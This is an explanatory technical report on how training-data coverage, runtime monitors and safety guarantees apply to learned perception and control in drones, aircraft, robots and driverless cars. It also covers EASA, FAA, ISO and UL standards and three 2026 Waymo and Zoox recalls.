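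When the monitor raised an alarm, the aircraft braked to a stop, which it could do without knowing its position. In 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed within the bound at every risk level, and there were almost no false alarms when the bound was as low as 5 per cent. With a bound of 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80 per cent of the runs that ended in an emergency stop would otherwise have failed. The method can't return to normal operation after an alarm, which may be acceptable for a taxiing aircraft, but less so for a car stopped in a motorway lane.

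### Steering back towards familiar states

Instead of stopping, a vehicle can return to states that its data covers. To try to keep their simulated quadcopter in such states, Feldman and colleagues forbade its controller from entering the region where the monitor would raise an alarm, but the quadcopter still collided in 36 per cent of flights. The constraint often made it fly along the edge of the forbidden region, close to the obstacles. The calibration flights no longer represented how it flew, so the guarantee did not apply.

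Their better method leaves the original controller in charge until the monitor raises an alarm, so the flight up to that point resembles the calibration flights. The controller plans one second ahead. If any planned state would trigger the monitor, the drone switches to a backup controller, which follows the nearest recorded safe flight. The drone returns to the original controller once it is close to that flight and the time of the predicted danger has passed, or after five seconds at most. With an allowed miss rate of 10 per cent, the drone collided in 3 of 50 flights (6 per cent).

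Feldman and colleagues also made 30 real flights with a monitor they had calibrated on 100 simulated flights in a model of the same room. The drone avoided behaviour they had marked as unsafe, such as flying through a ladder, though it sometimes briefly entered states that the monitor classified as risky. They attribute this to differences between the simulated and real drone.

A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position on these flights. A vehicle with only a camera would have to find its way back using the estimates that had triggered the alarm.

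Sun and Song's method avoids this problem by steering with image features instead of positions. A learned model predicts which features the camera will see after a proposed series of commands. When the current image is too far from the demonstrations, the method adjusts the commands to bring the predicted features closer to the nearest demonstrated ones. In one test on a real robot arm, neither the cup nor the saucer it needed was in view at the start. The method tilted the camera down until they appeared, while the original controller moved the wrong way until a joint reached its limit. In 40 attempts to fit a belt around two pulleys, the method raised the success rate from 55 to 75 per cent.

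The model that predicts these features has to work outside the region the demonstrations cover, so it needs data from there. For the belt task, Sun and Song recorded 400 extra runs from random starting positions. They did not test the method on vehicles, and it corrects only small, short-term deviations. A robot arm can often pause or retry, but a drone or car may travel several metres before a correction takes effect.

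## When does coverage give the wrong answer about safety?

Because engineers can't directly measure whether a vehicle's errors will cause an accident, they use distance to the training data as a substitute. A vehicle can stay close to its data and still crash, so treating closeness as proof of safety is dangerous. It can also go far from its data without harm, in which case a distance limit grounds or stops it unnecessarily.

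### Familiar places and unfamiliar commands

The training data for the simulated vehicle in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* contained many positions near an obstacle but few different steering commands there. A network learned from this data to predict the next camera image's features from the current image's features and the steering command.

If every training run that passed a certain spot turned right there, the data fit two explanations equally well, that the command turned the vehicle or that vehicles always turn right at that spot. A network that has learned the second explanation will predict a right turn even if the command is to steer left, into the obstacle. In the simulation, steering works the same way everywhere, and one command can change the heading by up to 3.6 degrees per step. But near the obstacle, the network's predictions changed less with the command than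 the features of the true next images did.

A monitor that compares the predicted features with those in the training data also misses this error, because the prediction for the left turn looks like a familiar right turn and so is close to the data. When the researchers altered the recorded commands near the obstacle, the average nearest-neighbour score stayed below the alarm threshold over the whole range they tested.

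The paper gives a condition under which the monitor is certain to miss a large error. Take one command from the training data and another that differs from it by $d$. Suppose the true outcome changes by at least $m\,d$ between the two, while the predicted outcome changes by at most $L\,d$. If the prediction error for the recorded command is $\varepsilon_0$, the error for the other command is at least $(m-L)\,d - \varepsilon_0$. The monitor's score rises by at most $K L\,d$, where $K$ limits how fast the score can change with the prediction. If the score for the recorded command is $\gamma$ below the threshold, the monitor accepts an error larger than $E$ whenever

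$$\frac{E + \varepsilon_0}{m - L} < d \le \frac{\gamma}{K L}$$

and $d$ is within the range where these limits hold. With illustrative values of $m = 1$, $L = 0.2$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.3$ and $K = 1$, every command that differs by between 0.5 and 1.5 units produces an error above 0.35 without an alarm. If $L$ were 0.9, no command would meet the condition, though the monitor could still miss some errors.

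The paper's remedy is to train the network with a penalty for responding too weakly to commands. The penalty applies only to the 30 per cent of training examples closest to others. In 200 simulated runs, a random driver supplied the commands, and a nearest-neighbour monitor overrode any whose predicted outcomes were unfamiliar. The vehicle stayed safe in 60 per cent of runs with the original network and in 80 per cent with the penalised one. Both networks had the same training data, so no measure of the data alone could have predicted the difference.

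Including the command in the distance, as Knuth and colleagues did for their motion model, would help. An unfamiliar command would then count as far from the data regardless of what the network predicts. The engineer would still have to choose how much weight to give a change of command, and a large weight would also rule out emergency manoeuvres that no training run contains.

### A drone that copied its last command

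In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a drone policy on about 5.5 million frames from an expert program that was given the position of every tree. The policy receives colour and depth images, the next waypoint and the drone's own motion, and returns velocity commands. On held-out expert frames, the median error of its first command was 0.02 metres per second. In simulated forests, the policy completed none of 60 missions. About half ended in a crash and the rest ran out of time.

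The policy's inputs included the last command the drone had received. The expert's commands usually change by no more than about 0.02 metres per second from one frame to the next, so a policy can score almost perfectly on stored frames by repeating the last command and ignoring the camera.

Lee tested for this by replacing one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Replacing the last command changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, compared with 0.01 for the image or the waypoint. A version trained without the last command copied the measured velocity instead and also failed every mission. Copying works on stored data because the expert supplies a good command to copy. In flight, the policy copies its own output, so an error carries over to the next command uncorrected.

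The result mainly shows that accuracy on stored data can fail as a proxy for safety. It doesn't show that the drone crashed while close to its training data, because Lee did not measure distances to that data and a large number of frames doesn't prove coverage. Some evidence suggests that the drone was in unfamiliar situations. On states that a later policy had flown, the original policy's median error was 0.50 metres per second, 25 times its error on expert frames. In about a third of those states, even the correct command pointed outside the camera's view or towards an area with no valid depth reading, compared with 3.7 per cent of frames on the expert's own flights.

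But adding data from such states did little to solve the problem. That later policy was trained on the expert's commands for states from the original policy's flights, yet its error on the states it reached itself was still 0.49 metres per second. It completed 38 of 180 missions, and the next policy, trained after another round of data collection, completed 23. On expert frames, both policies still followed the last command and made almost no use of the image.

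Whether the original data had a gap depends on which variables the engineer compares. In the expert's flights, the last command was almost always still right for the current image, so the training data rarely included frames where the command needed to change. Measuring coverage of positions would not reveal this gap, but measuring coverage of combinations of image and last command would. The data for the vehicle near the obstacle had the same kind of gap, with many examples of each place but few of what else could happen there.

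Lee's drone also had a monitor that made it brake when five predictors of the next image's features disagreed. In a separate set of flights, Lee traced 27 crashes of the first retrained policy. The monitor was not making the drone brake in the last second before any of them, partly because Lee had set its threshold to allow only about one false alarm per 20 minutes of flight. The predictors may also have agreed because the images were ordinary, even though the drone was about to hit a tree.

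### Light, weather and new objects

If a drone hovers at dusk exactly where it took a training image at noon, its nearest-point distance is zero because its state doesn't include lighting. Likewise, the state of the simulated aircraft that ran off its runway didn't include the rain.

The guarantee can absorb a small change of this kind. In the earlier example of a drone on a straight line, the slope bound was 0.2, the training error 5 centimetres, the validity radius 1 metre, the planned distance 30 centimetres and the noise sensitivity 2. Suppose dusk can add up to $b$ metres to the perception error at any position. The training error in the distance budget becomes $0.05 + b$, and the guarantee holds if

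$$0.3 + 2\,(0.05 + b + 0.2) \le 1$$

so $b$ can be at most 10 centimetres. At 11 centimetres the guarantee is lost, although the drone's path and its distance from the data are the same as before.

A monitor that compares images can detect a change in light but may miss a small object that matters more. Suppose a car's camera records 800 by 600 pixels through a lens with a 90-degree view. A pedestrian 40 metres ahead is then about 17 pixels high and 5 wide, or one pixel in 5,600. A passing cloud changes the brightness of nearly every pixel. If the engineer sets the threshold high enough that clouds don't trigger the monitor, a monitor that compares raw pixels will probably miss the pedestrian too. Comparing learned features may better distinguish pedestrians from changes in light, provided training has made those features sensitive to pedestrians.

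Tests on a real four-legged robot in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* suggest that learned features don't always solve this. The robot learned from an hour of collision-free driving with two cameras. In 50 runs with random commands, a nearest-neighbour monitor on the original network's features overrode only 5 per cent of the commands, and only 24 per cent of runs were safe. With the penalised network, the share of safe runs rose to 38 per cent. The paper links the poor result to real-world visual variation that no dataset can fully cover. The distance measure was also partly responsible, because with a different score for unfamiliar predictions, from a flow-matching network, 90 per cent of the same robot's runs were safe before the penalty and all 50 were safe after it.

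### The reply to these failures

None of these cases contradicts the theorem of Dean and colleagues, because each violates at least one of its assumptions. The theorem assumes that engineers know the equations of motion, but the vehicle near the obstacle had to learn them. It also requires a perception map with a valid slope bound and a controller with a known noise sensitivity. Lee's policy had neither, because it produced commands directly from its inputs. The basic theorem also assumes that the image depends only on the state. At dusk the image depends on the light too, so the assumption fails unless the engineer adds light to the state or limits its effect on the error.

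The car whose training data was missing headings is a harder case, because it used a separate perception map and known equations of motion. Its path looked well covered when Dean and Recht compared positions alone. That comparison would not have been enough to establish the car's safety under the theorem, because heading affected the image and the error was sensitive to heading.

The reply therefore defends the theorem, but it doesn't justify relying on a coverage distance without checking the slope bound, the controller and the list of variables.

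### Accurate estimates far from the data

Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested the opposite case, in which a view is far from the training cameras. A model had to estimate from one image the horizontal direction from which a camera sees two objects. In the rendered images, the centre of each object stayed at the same pixel in every view, so the model could not infer the direction from the objects' positions in the image.

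Ding used eight existing vision models, already trained on large image collections, without changing them. A linear map, fitted on 33 scenes, converted each model's internal features into a direction. The cameras for these scenes lay on six circles, and the test cameras lay on four ellipses around objects in eight other scenes. Ding counted a test view as within coverage if its camera was less than 0.25 object separations from the nearest training camera, and as outside if it was at least 0.5 away. Of the 448 test views, 200 were within coverage, 203 were outside and 45 were in between.

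With spheres as the objects, seven models were wrong by 2 to 5 degrees on average within coverage and by 6 to 8 degrees outside it. The exception was Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator. A random guess would be wrong by 90 degrees on average. For comparison, Ding trained a small network on measurements of the objects' sizes, shapes and shadows.

| Method and objects | Average error within coverage | Average error outside coverage |
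|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (an image encoder), spheres | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| Stable Diffusion 3, spheres | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| Network with measured geometry, spheres | 2.4° | 63.4° |
| DINOv2, cylinders | 1.2° | 54.6° |
| DINOv2, scanned household objects | 10.4° | 47.5° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, scanned household objects | 6.8° | 14.4° |

DINOv2 and the geometry network were about equally accurate within coverage and were tested from the same camera positions, so neither distance nor accuracy on covered views could have shown which would fail farther out. Rejecting every view beyond 0.5 separations would have been right for one network and far too strict for the other.

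This advantage disappeared with cylinders. Within coverage, DINOv2 was more accurate on cylinders than on spheres, but outside coverage its error on cylinders was eight times its error on spheres. Ding suggests that the linear map relied on the visible top of the cylinder, which changes with the camera's height as well as its direction. Every view outside coverage had a camera elevation not found in training views from similar directions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of elevation from that of distance.

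These results come from still images, with no vehicle being controlled, and they are averages, whereas a guarantee depends on the largest error. Even 7 degrees can be too much, because a car that held that heading error at 20 metres per second would drift sideways 2.4 metres every second. The results still show that a perception system can keep working outside the region its fitting data covers. In the driving simulations, SLAM similarly kept the car on a path where the weighted average of training positions had failed.

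The theorem makes no claim about a vehicle that fails the distance budget, so such a vehicle may still be safe. An engineer who grounds every vehicle beyond a fixed distance from the training data is treating a sufficient condition for safety as a necessary one.

### Training data that nobody can list

In Ding's experiment, "outside coverage" means only outside the 33 scenes used to fit the linear map, which is the last step of the system. The eight models had already been trained on many other images, and Ding notes that these may well have included similar viewpoints.

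A vehicle that uses a pretrained model has two sets of training data. The engineer knows which images were used for fitting but may not know which were used for pretraining. Even a list of the pretraining images would not be enough to calculate the reference coverage distance, because an ordinary photograph of a street comes with no lateral offset or heading relative to the lane the car has to follow. The engineer could compare only images or features.

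Distance from the fitting data may overstate how unfamiliar a view is, while distance from the pretraining data could understate it. A model may have seen thousands of photographs taken at dusk without learning anything from them that helps locate a car in its lane. On Ding's scanned objects, the average errors outside coverage ranged from 14 to 108 degrees across seven pretrained models, so a large pretraining set does not guarantee that the features will suit a particular task.

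An engineer can instead measure whether pretraining reduces the slope bound or extends the validity radius around the fitting data, and by how much. In Ding's three distance bands, the average error on spheres rose from 2.6 to 5.5 and then 6.8 degrees for DINOv2, and from 2.4 to 10.1 and then 63.4 degrees for the geometry network. An engineer can make this comparison without knowing the pretraining data, but the test images have to be new. If some were in the pretraining data, the model might do better on them than on the road, and an engineer without access to that data can't rule this out. Images recorded after pretraining, in the place where the vehicle will operate, are the safest choice.

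### Errors that do not affect the task

A perception error far from the training data may also be large and harmless. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) studied a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep upright using a camera. When the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side, estimates of 0.4 and 0 are both wrong by 0.2 radians, but the second is much more dangerous. An estimate of 0.4 makes the controller push the pendulum back, as it should, while an estimate of 0 makes the controller do nothing, and the pendulum keeps falling.

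To measure how much accurate perception matters in each state, Corso and colleagues calculated a risk for each combination of state and perception error. They assumed a distribution for later errors and worked out the future cost of making a given error now. A setting determines whether the risk is the average cost over all outcomes or over only the worst ones. For each state, they then subtracted the risk of no error from the risk of the most harmful error. The result is zero if the pendulum will fall whatever the controller does, and large if a correct command can still prevent the fall.

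Corso and colleagues then chose training data according to this difference. With 50 examples spread evenly over the states, the pendulum stayed within its safety limits for an average of 152 time steps. With 50 examples concentrated where errors mattered, it lasted the full 500 steps in every trial. They did not calculate covering radii, but concentrating the examples probably left larger gaps elsewhere. If so, a covering radius over all states would wrongly favor the evenly spread dataset.

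A more realistic test used a camera to detect other aircraft. If it detected one, a controller could tell the aircraft to climb or descend. The most important images came from encounters with just enough time left to avoid a collision. In 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision without a manoeuvre, training on more of these images reduced near collisions by 33 per cent. Also adding the risk to the training objective brought the reduction to 37 per cent.

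The theorem of Dean and colleagues partly accounts for the task, because the noise sensitivity depends on how the vehicle and controller respond to errors. But it assumes that every error has the most harmful direction and timing, and it applies the same sensitivity in every state. A risk function can relax both assumptions, but it relies on an assumed distribution of errors, and Corso and colleagues state that their method gives no safety guarantee. Engineers know least about that distribution far from the data, so it would be hard to use the function to excuse large errors there.

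### How far can an engineer check the assumptions?

After a crash, engineers can nearly always name a variable that the coverage measure left out. This helps them only if some test could have exposed the omission before the vehicle operated. Such a test existed for several of the failures above.

| Failure | What the data or distance left out | Possible test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions near the obstacle | Different steering commands at the same place | Plot the spread of recorded commands at each place |
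| Drone copies its last command | Frames in which the last command is wrong | Swap inputs between stored frames |
| Car loses control on a well-covered path | Views with the camera turned to one side | Turn the camera at known positions |
| Errors at dusk or in rain | Light and weather | Record or render the same places in other conditions |
| Errors from a cause nobody has thought of | Unknown | No specific test |

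The tests for commands and copying need no new images. Lee's swap test uses only the finished policy and stored frames, and it could have revealed the copying before the first mission. The tests for heading and weather need new images with known positions, which are easy to make in a simulator but expensive to collect on a road. All of these tests depend on someone first suspecting that the variable matters.

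The slope bound is harder to check, even when the list of variables is complete, because the theorem allows no violations and no finite set of images can prove there are none. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 independent images from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, and all of them satisfy the bound. The engineer can then be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.3 per cent of images violate it. At 20 images per second, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean one violation every 17 seconds on average. To reduce the limit to one violation an hour, the engineer would need about 216,000 independent images without a violation.

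An engineer who can't verify the slope bound, or the smoothness constant that Dean and Recht use instead, can't rely on the theory to certify the vehicle. The theory is still useful for design, because the distance budget shows how much more error the vehicle could tolerate, such as the 10 centimetres at dusk. The engineer could then use a risk function like that of Corso and colleagues to decide where to look for violations first, since a violation matters less where the vehicle has room to recover than beside an obstacle.

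Another option is to add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the learned model being right. Lee added a program that stores the last 15 seconds of depth readings and alters any command that would take the drone too close to an obstacle in those readings. It raised the first retrained policy's success from 21 to 52 per cent of 180 missions and cut crashes from 72 to 22 per cent, with no change to the policy or its training data. But the share of missions that ran out of time rose from 3 to 23 per cent. The program has no formal guarantee, and it uses depth from the same camera as the policy, so a fault in that camera could cause errors in both.

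## What do regulators and standards ask about data coverage?

Regulators and standards bodies ask whether the training data represent the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to operate, such as its roads, weather and speeds. They rarely ask how far a vehicle is from its nearest training example. Dean and colleagues' guarantee applies to one vehicle near one reference trajectory, but a certification authority has to consider every flight or drive that its approval would permit. Many of the conditions that matter to the authority, such as rain or terrain type, are also not part of the vehicle's state.

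### One drone, two tests

Suppose a drone carries parcels across a yard in all weathers, and it rains on a tenth of its flights. On one dry afternoon, engineers record an image every 10 centimetres along the usual route. Every point on the route is within 5 centimetres of a training position, so the dataset easily passes a distance test based on position. But it contains no images of rain, so it doesn't represent the operational design domain.

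Suppose the engineers instead pick 1,000 images at random from a year of flights. About 100 show rain, which is the right proportion. If one flight in 500 makes a detour around a parked lorry, only about two images come from such flights, and much of the detour may be metres from any training position. The dataset represents the domain well, but it offers no guarantee for a drone on the detour.

Extra images of the detour would reduce the distance. Unless the engineers gave them less weight, they would also make the dataset less representative, because detours would be more common in the data than in operation. Filling a gap anywhere in the data improves the result of a distance test, but a test of representativeness checks whether the proportions match those in operation.

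### Coverage in an aircraft's safety assessment

Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues at the Swiss company Daedalean applied both ideas to a real system in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), a report from a joint project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The report is dated 27 November 2021, and the FAA released it in May 2022, according to Future Transport News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*. It is not FAA policy.

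The system uses a camera to guide a small aircraft towards a runway. A neural network reduces a 128-by-128-pixel image of the runway to six numbers that describe the runway's outline in the image. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. The system is therefore modular, like the lane-keeping car, and its perception error is well defined.

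The coverage analysis starts from the conditions in which the system must work. The sample requirements include a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway, a height of 100 to 2,300 feet above it, and limits on the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness. Balduzzi and colleagues derived a list of operating parameters from such conditions. The parameters describe the aircraft's pose, the sun, season and weather, and the runway and surrounding terrain.

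They then divided the range of each continuous parameter into $n$ equal intervals, which cuts the operating space into boxes. With $m$ continuous parameters, and discrete parameters that have $|D_1|, \dots, |D_p|$ possible values, the coverage ratio is

$$\frac{\text{number of boxes that contain an image}}{n^m\, |D_1| \cdots |D_p|}$$

Dividing each position parameter into ten intervals gave 1,000 boxes, about 700 of which contained images. The result depends on the size of the boxes. With one interval per parameter, there is a single box, and any dataset scores 100 per cent. The calculation counted both training and validation images, although the network learned only from the training images.

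A ratio of 100 per cent would limit the nearest-point distance, because every position would share a box with an image and so be at most one box width from it along each axis. A ratio of 70 per cent gives no such limit, because if the empty boxes lie together, a position among them can be several box widths from the nearest image.

Some of the gaps in this dataset are clustered. There were few images from approaches that were both steep and far to one side, or from positions close to the runway but at a large angle to it. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that data for these situations are hard to collect because flying in them is dangerous. Good pilots avoid them, but an aircraft that steers by its own estimates could drift into them if those estimates are wrong. Augmented or synthetic images could fill the gaps, but the coverage analysis did not account for them.

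Using all the parameters at once would make the ratio almost meaningless. The list contains ten continuous parameters, so dividing each into ten intervals would give ten billion boxes. The project's roughly 200,000 real images could occupy at most one box in 50,000. The report instead plots most parameters in pairs, which can hide missing combinations of three or more.

Engineers use their judgement to decide which gaps in the data matter. Balduzzi and colleagues had no images with the sun near its highest possible elevation, but this did not concern them because the sun affects the camera in practically the same way at 70 degrees as at 90. They did want more images in bad weather, over desert and of runways wider than 50 metres, and they concluded that the data were "not complete enough". They did not set a minimum coverage ratio.

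The images were densest around ordinary approaches, with small sideways deviations and descent angles of 3.5 to 4.5 degrees. Balduzzi and colleagues consider this an advantage because most landings will be like that. They use the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) terminology, in which data are representative if their distribution matches that of the data met in operation. This is a stronger requirement than completeness. An aircraft on an ordinary approach to a desert runway would have a pose close to those in the training data, but the dataset would still not represent the desert surroundings.

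### What a representative sample can prove

Representativeness matters because statistical guarantees depend on it. Balduzzi and colleagues divide each error by the uncertainty that the network itself reported, and assume that the results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over $n$ independent test images then differs from the true average in operation by at most

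$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\;\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

except with probability $\delta$. (The function $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the error function, and equals about 4.05 for $\delta = 10^{-8}$.) With $\sigma = 5$, the upper limit that they assume, 20,000 images give an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.2.

This formula does not depend on the number of operating parameters. Four times as many images halve $\varepsilon$ whether the images vary in two ways or in twenty, so the test avoids the exponential growth in data that a covering radius requires. But the test limits only an average, which can be near zero because large errors cancel, or even when a single bad point makes the controller fail.

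The images must also be independent, which is hard to achieve. In Florida, Balduzzi and colleagues collected about 20,000 images from 40 approaches, at six images per second. If the error stayed constant throughout each approach, these would count as only 40 independent images, and $\varepsilon$ would be about 4.5. Real errors are probably somewhere between constant within an approach and independent from image to image.

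The choice of validation images can hide the same problem. One of the project's validation sets was a random selection of frames, some recorded a fraction of a second before or after a training frame. A network can do well on such a set without having learned much about other runways. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also set aside whole approaches and whole runways, and found that the bias in the network's validation errors came mostly from runways absent from its training data.

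The system flew 18 approaches in March 2021, some of them to a runway where the engineers had already collected data from 25 approaches. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how the system would perform at unfamiliar airports. On one flight, the guidance was slightly inaccurate because a database contained wrong information about the runway, which more training images could not have corrected.

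The evidence an engineer must provide also depends on who is in control. Balduzzi and colleagues rate undetected wrong guidance as a major failure if a pilot is watching the runway, since the pilot can correct it, and as a catastrophic one if the aircraft lands itself. The autonomous version would need an independent monitor that compares the guidance with data from other sensors. The design already checks image quality and whether several networks disagree, but the functions that would report a loss of guidance did not yet exist at the time of the test flights.

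### European rules and the drones they reach

In its guidance on machine learning, a concept paper whose second issue appeared in 2024, EASA tells applicants to define an operational design domain for the learned component and show that the data are complete and representative of it. The system should also monitor during operation whether its inputs stay within the limits for which its performance is assured. The guidance doesn't prescribe a particular distance measure or monitor. EASA has since moved from guidance towards rules.

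In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include Article 10, under which datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose. Datasets must also reflect the geographical and functional setting in which the system will operate. These requirements are qualitative, so how much data is sufficient has to be argued case by case. For aircraft, the requirements take effect through aviation rules rather than directly.

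EASA's regulatory proposal on AI for aviation is the first of two steps. The second, planned for 2026, is to apply the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The first step prepares for two levels of AI: assistance to a person and teamwork between a person and a machine. A drone that flies by camera with nobody able to override it belongs to a higher level of autonomy than either.

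The rulemaking covers drones in principle. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency invited comments from both manned and unmanned aviation, and EASA lists manufacturers and operators of unmanned aircraft among those affected. Being listed does not by itself place any duty on them. Whether a small camera drone will have to meet the data requirements depends on how the second step of the rulemaking applies them to the different classes of drone.

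Two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are jointly writing a more detailed standard for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that contain machine learning. SAE International calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE opened a draft to comments on 1 August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, the joint committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's list of the group's documents gives a target of 31 December 2026. The standard appears to be still a draft.

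The same committee published a classification of AI techniques that covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to EUROCAE (2024). The planned standard could therefore apply to drones, but it is a process standard for products that need certification approval. Many small drones never go through certification, so the standard is more likely to affect large cargo drones and air taxis.

In the United States, the FAA is still sponsoring research into how an applicant could make the safety case. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) write that existing certification standards may not be adequate for machine-learning systems. Their example is a hypothetical aircraft that keeps itself on the runway's centreline after touchdown, using a network that estimates lateral distance and heading from camera images.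 The lane-keeping car uses the same two quantities.

Their method requires an argument that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs, that the system behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions, and that anything else the system does has no unacceptable effect on safety. Paul and colleagues maintain that testing the network alone is not enough, and that the argument must connect the network's training and test data to hazards for the whole aircraft. This approach is similar to the theorem of Dean and colleagues, which combines properties of the data, the perception map and the controller. The July 2026 report is not FAA policy either.

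### Standards for road vehicles

Three standards address similar questions for cars. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed, such as when a camera system misreads a scene. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A list of operating parameters can help the manufacturer find missing combinations, but a scenario can remain unknown if nobody thought of the relevant parameter.

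ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It treats datasets as safety-related products with their own requirements, including completeness and representativeness, and says engineers should trace these requirements to the AI's function. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. The developer has to explain why the training and test data are adequate for the operational design domain and how the vehicle will handle departures from it.

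None of the three sets a maximum distance from the training data or a minimum coverage ratio. A universal number would make little sense, because data that are enough for one controller's guarantee may not be enough for another's, as with the three drone controllers compared earlier. But without a fixed threshold, two manufacturers can both report high coverage while using different parameters and box sizes, so an assessor has to examine those choices as well as the result.

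### Three recalls in 2026

US recalls show how a regulator handles failures after vehicles are on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the forms in which companies describe a defect, its cause and the remedy. In 2026, Waymo and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox each recalled driverless cars that had entered places they should have avoided. These cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the recalls do not directly test vision-only control.

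| | Waymo, flooded roads | Waymo, construction zones | Zoox, smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 6 May | June, amended 2 July | 16 July |
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 | 105 |
| Defect | The car may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road | The car may enter freeway construction zones at speed | The software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke |
| Cause field on the form | Blank | Blank | Blank |
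| Operating restriction | No driving in conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads | Limits on freeway driving until the company had addressed the causes | Stronger measures to avoid active fire scenes |
| Software remedy | Final remedy in development at the time of filing | On all driverless-capable vehicles by 29 June | Released on 15 July |

Neither company attributed a recall to missing training data. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the flood case. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be impassable, and drove on at reduced speed. More training images of floods might not have prevented this, because the car detected the hazard but responded inadequately.

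The construction-zone recall followed at least 13 incidents. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in April six Waymo cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo stated that its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Only the recognition failure could result from poor data coverage, and it could also have other causes, such as the way the system combines data from its sensors.

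The remedy addresses both possibilities. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car if it may already be inside one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff help more if a car enters a zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The smoke recall looks most like a gap in perception. On 20 June, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and had no cones around it, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under remote guidance. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox said that its update improved an existing ability to detect smoke, and that it had experienced no other event of this kind. The smoke detection did not work well enough in this scene, possibly because the training data lacked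 similar images, smoke obscured the sensors, or the system responded too late to smoke it had detected.

Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before Zoox's recall became public, the top US vehicle-safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA also aims to complete broader competency standards for autonomous vehicles before President Trump's current term ends. Such standards could test how a car behaves near a fire without requiring any check of what its training data contained.

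In all three recalls, the company's first measures changed where or when the cars could drive. A smaller operational design domain can improve coverage without any new data. In the runway example, about 700 of 1,000 boxes contained images. If the operator ruled out conditions that accounted for 200 of the empty boxes, the coverage ratio would rise from 70 to 87.5 per cent without changing the network.

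This works only if the vehicle stays within the smaller domain. Waymo implemented its flood restriction through weather-related controls and changes to its maps, which can keep cars away from roads where flooding is likely. A burst water main on a dry day would be harder to anticipate. Planned roadworks can go on a map before a car sets out, but a new fire usually can't, so the car has to either recognise the smoke itself or receive a warning from someone who has.
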